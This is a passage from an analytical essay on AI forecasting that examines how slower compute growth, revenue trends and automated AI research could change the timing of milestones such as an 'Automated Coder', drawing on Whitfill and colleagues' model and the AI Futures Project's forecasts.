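| Compute quadruples each year | 6.8 months | 4.2 years |
| Compute doubles; algorithms depend only on compute | 13.6 months | 8.3 years |
| Compute doubles; algorithms also depend on researchers, whose number keeps growing as before | about 12 months | about 7.5 years |
| Compute doubles; algorithms improve as fast as before | 9.1 months | 5.6 years |

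The third case uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that halving compute growth would slow time horizon growth by about 45% if OpenAI's staff kept growing by 60% a year. In the last case, time horizon growth slows by about 26%. Most of the disagreement about a compute slowdown is therefore about how it would affect research.

The direct evidence for a constant *γ* comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so comparing them can isolate the effect of compute. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within families and benchmarks, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each developer used its compute. However, most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off somewhat for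 the largest models. The comparison also cannot test the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because the algorithms barely changed.

For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, reported in September 2025. The projection implied that compute would grow at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after that. In this forecast, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of in 2029 as it would if compute growth didn't slow. The slowdown delays a one-week horizon by only two years, but it delays a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate by seven. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If returns to compute are diminishing, and there are hints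 of this in the largest Llama and Qwen models, even the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years.

Spending projections have risen since then, but a higher projection shortens these delays only if it means more research compute before the slowdown or a milder slowdown. Suppose a new plan gives OpenAI twice as much research compute in 2030 as the old one, with the same growth rate afterwards. If compute then doubles each year, later milestones come a year earlier. If spending stays flat and compute grows only because hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, they come about two years earlier. The extra compute saves more time when later growth is slow, but it doesn't return growth to the old trend.

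Higher spending might also buy less compute than Whitfill and colleagues project. They assume FLOP per dollar will improve at its historical rate, but AI chips became more expensive to rent in 2026. A company that brings spending forward could also reach its financial limits sooner, making the later slowdown sharper.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that compute and investment can feasibly keep growing at recent rates until 2030, and considers a change in investor sentiment one of the more credible reasons they might not.

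### Compute and revenue in the AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through December 2027 and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold a year, so that company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. By December 2027, the company would devote about 35% of its compute to research experiments and only about a fifth to final training runs.

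Later that year, the AI Futures Project replaced the scenario's timelines model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the new model, more training compute directly raises effective compute, and more experimental compute helps researchers find better software. The modellers set paths for compute and staff in advance, and assume that growth in both slows because chip production, investment, recruitment and energy all have limits.

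The new model predicted a superhuman coder, an AI far more productive than a company's best programmers, in December 2031, about five years later than the old model did. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of the delay, and treating experimental compute as an input to research accounted for another. The largest part, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it reached that level. In most of the new model's simulations, better software contributes more than half of the progress towards human-level AI, so the spending path matters less than in Cotra's model.

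The AI Futures Project now mainly forecasts a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's 2025 model estimated the effective compute this milestone requires by extrapolating METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, so the group added two other methods in August 2026.

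One forecast uses the leading developer's revenue. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has been rising about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. They expect growth to slow, and assume that revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, someone would expect an Automated Coder in about 15 months if they think a company that had one would earn ten times today's revenue, or in about 31 months if they think it would earn a hundred times as much.

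Revenue serves here as a measure of how capable AI has become. It doesn't increase the model's compute budget, which is set separately. The measure is imperfect because a company can also earn more by moving chips from research to paying customers or by raising its profit margin. The forecasters try to allow for this when they choose their numbers.

The other new method, which they trust most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the current speed-up at 2 times and expects an Automated Coder at 20 times. He thinks the gain, the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

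*log<sub>2</sub>(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months,*

or until about May 2028. This simple version has no compute in it, but the full model adjusts the trend for changes in compute growth.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year. The August update changed it only slightly. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same few people chose the parameters and all three methods use the same compute projection. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential models of this kind and compare their predictions with outcomes.

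That compute projection dates from December 2025. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, said in August that he had since become more optimistic about capital expenditure. Analysts' estimates of hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 have risen by about half since late 2025. If the leading developer's compute rose by the same proportion, and compute was growing 3.4-fold a year, the developer would reach a given level of compute about four months earlier than projected. An Automated Coder would arrive less than four months earlier, because software progress also takes time.

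The August version also explicitly simulates the leading company's training run. A better algorithm helps only once the developer has trained a model with it, so progress after the Automated Coder is somewhat slower than in the earlier version. The forecasters also say their dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't deliberately slow it down.

### Does compute growth drive capability?

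Comparisons of models that use the same algorithms show that more training compute improves a model. They are better evidence than the parallel growth of compute and capability, which doesn't by itself show that one drives the other. They are much less informative about how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. They think this progress takes resources, because developers need to run experiments to find the improvements. A developer can therefore train a better model this year with the same compute as last year, but still depend on growing research budgets to keep doing so.

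Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the best recent example of a change in method. Since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, the extra 8 points a year match the gain from increasing compute a further 3.4-fold each year. This probably overstates the effect of reasoning, since developers have put much of their effort into reasoning models and might otherwise have improved non-reasoning models faster.

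In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that progress had sped up because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. He expected progress to return towards its long-run average once this stage took up most of their training compute and could no longer grow so quickly. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project still put the pace at 15 ECI points a year. The faster pace has so far lasted longer than he expected, though progress may still slow.

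OpenAI's budget gives a rough test of proportionality. The company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and roughly $8 billion in 2025, about half of its compute spending that year. If each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation in 2025 as in 2024, research compute grew about 2.2-fold. Whitfill and colleagues' formula then implies that the time horizon should double in about a year, but by late 2025 the time horizon of leading models was doubling about every four months. The spending estimates are rough, other developers may have expanded research faster, and the formula describes long-run growth rather than a single year. Still, progress sped up while OpenAI was moving a large share of its compute from research to customers.

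Revenue from serving users can fund later progress, and longer inference can raise capability directly. Whitfill and colleagues leave inference out of their compute data, so their model captures neither effect. A forecaster who uses total compute spending instead includes too much, because some of that money only lets more people use the same model.

The strongest challenge to the link between spending and progress is that AI might improve its own software without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility from their main model by making compute the only input to algorithmic research. In the version that includes researchers, labour has about twice the weight of experimental compute. Research labour in that version would have to grow almost sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to make up for compute growth falling from fourfold to twofold. The number of human researchers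 can't grow that fast for long, but the number of AI systems doing research might. This version also assumes that labour can replace compute indefinitely, which would be false if every new idea still needed a large experiment.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 model treats the question as one of research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It asks whether, once AI does all the research, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each takes 70% as long as the one before, the whole series would take only

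*6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months,*

although progress would reach some physical or intellectual limit before then. If each takes 20% longer than the last, just ten doublings would take about 13 years. With median parameters, the model gives the second result, but doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations. These estimates rest partly on how quickly AI has passed through the human range of ability on other tasks, since nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research.

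Even in this model, faster coding helps less and less as a shortage of chips delays experiments, and in some simulations progress stalls until the developer gets more compute. In those cases, spending could become important again after AI had automated all of the research. In the simulations where doublings keep getting faster, developers would need little new hardware to continue, so a forecast of their investment would be of very little use in predicting how quickly AI improved.
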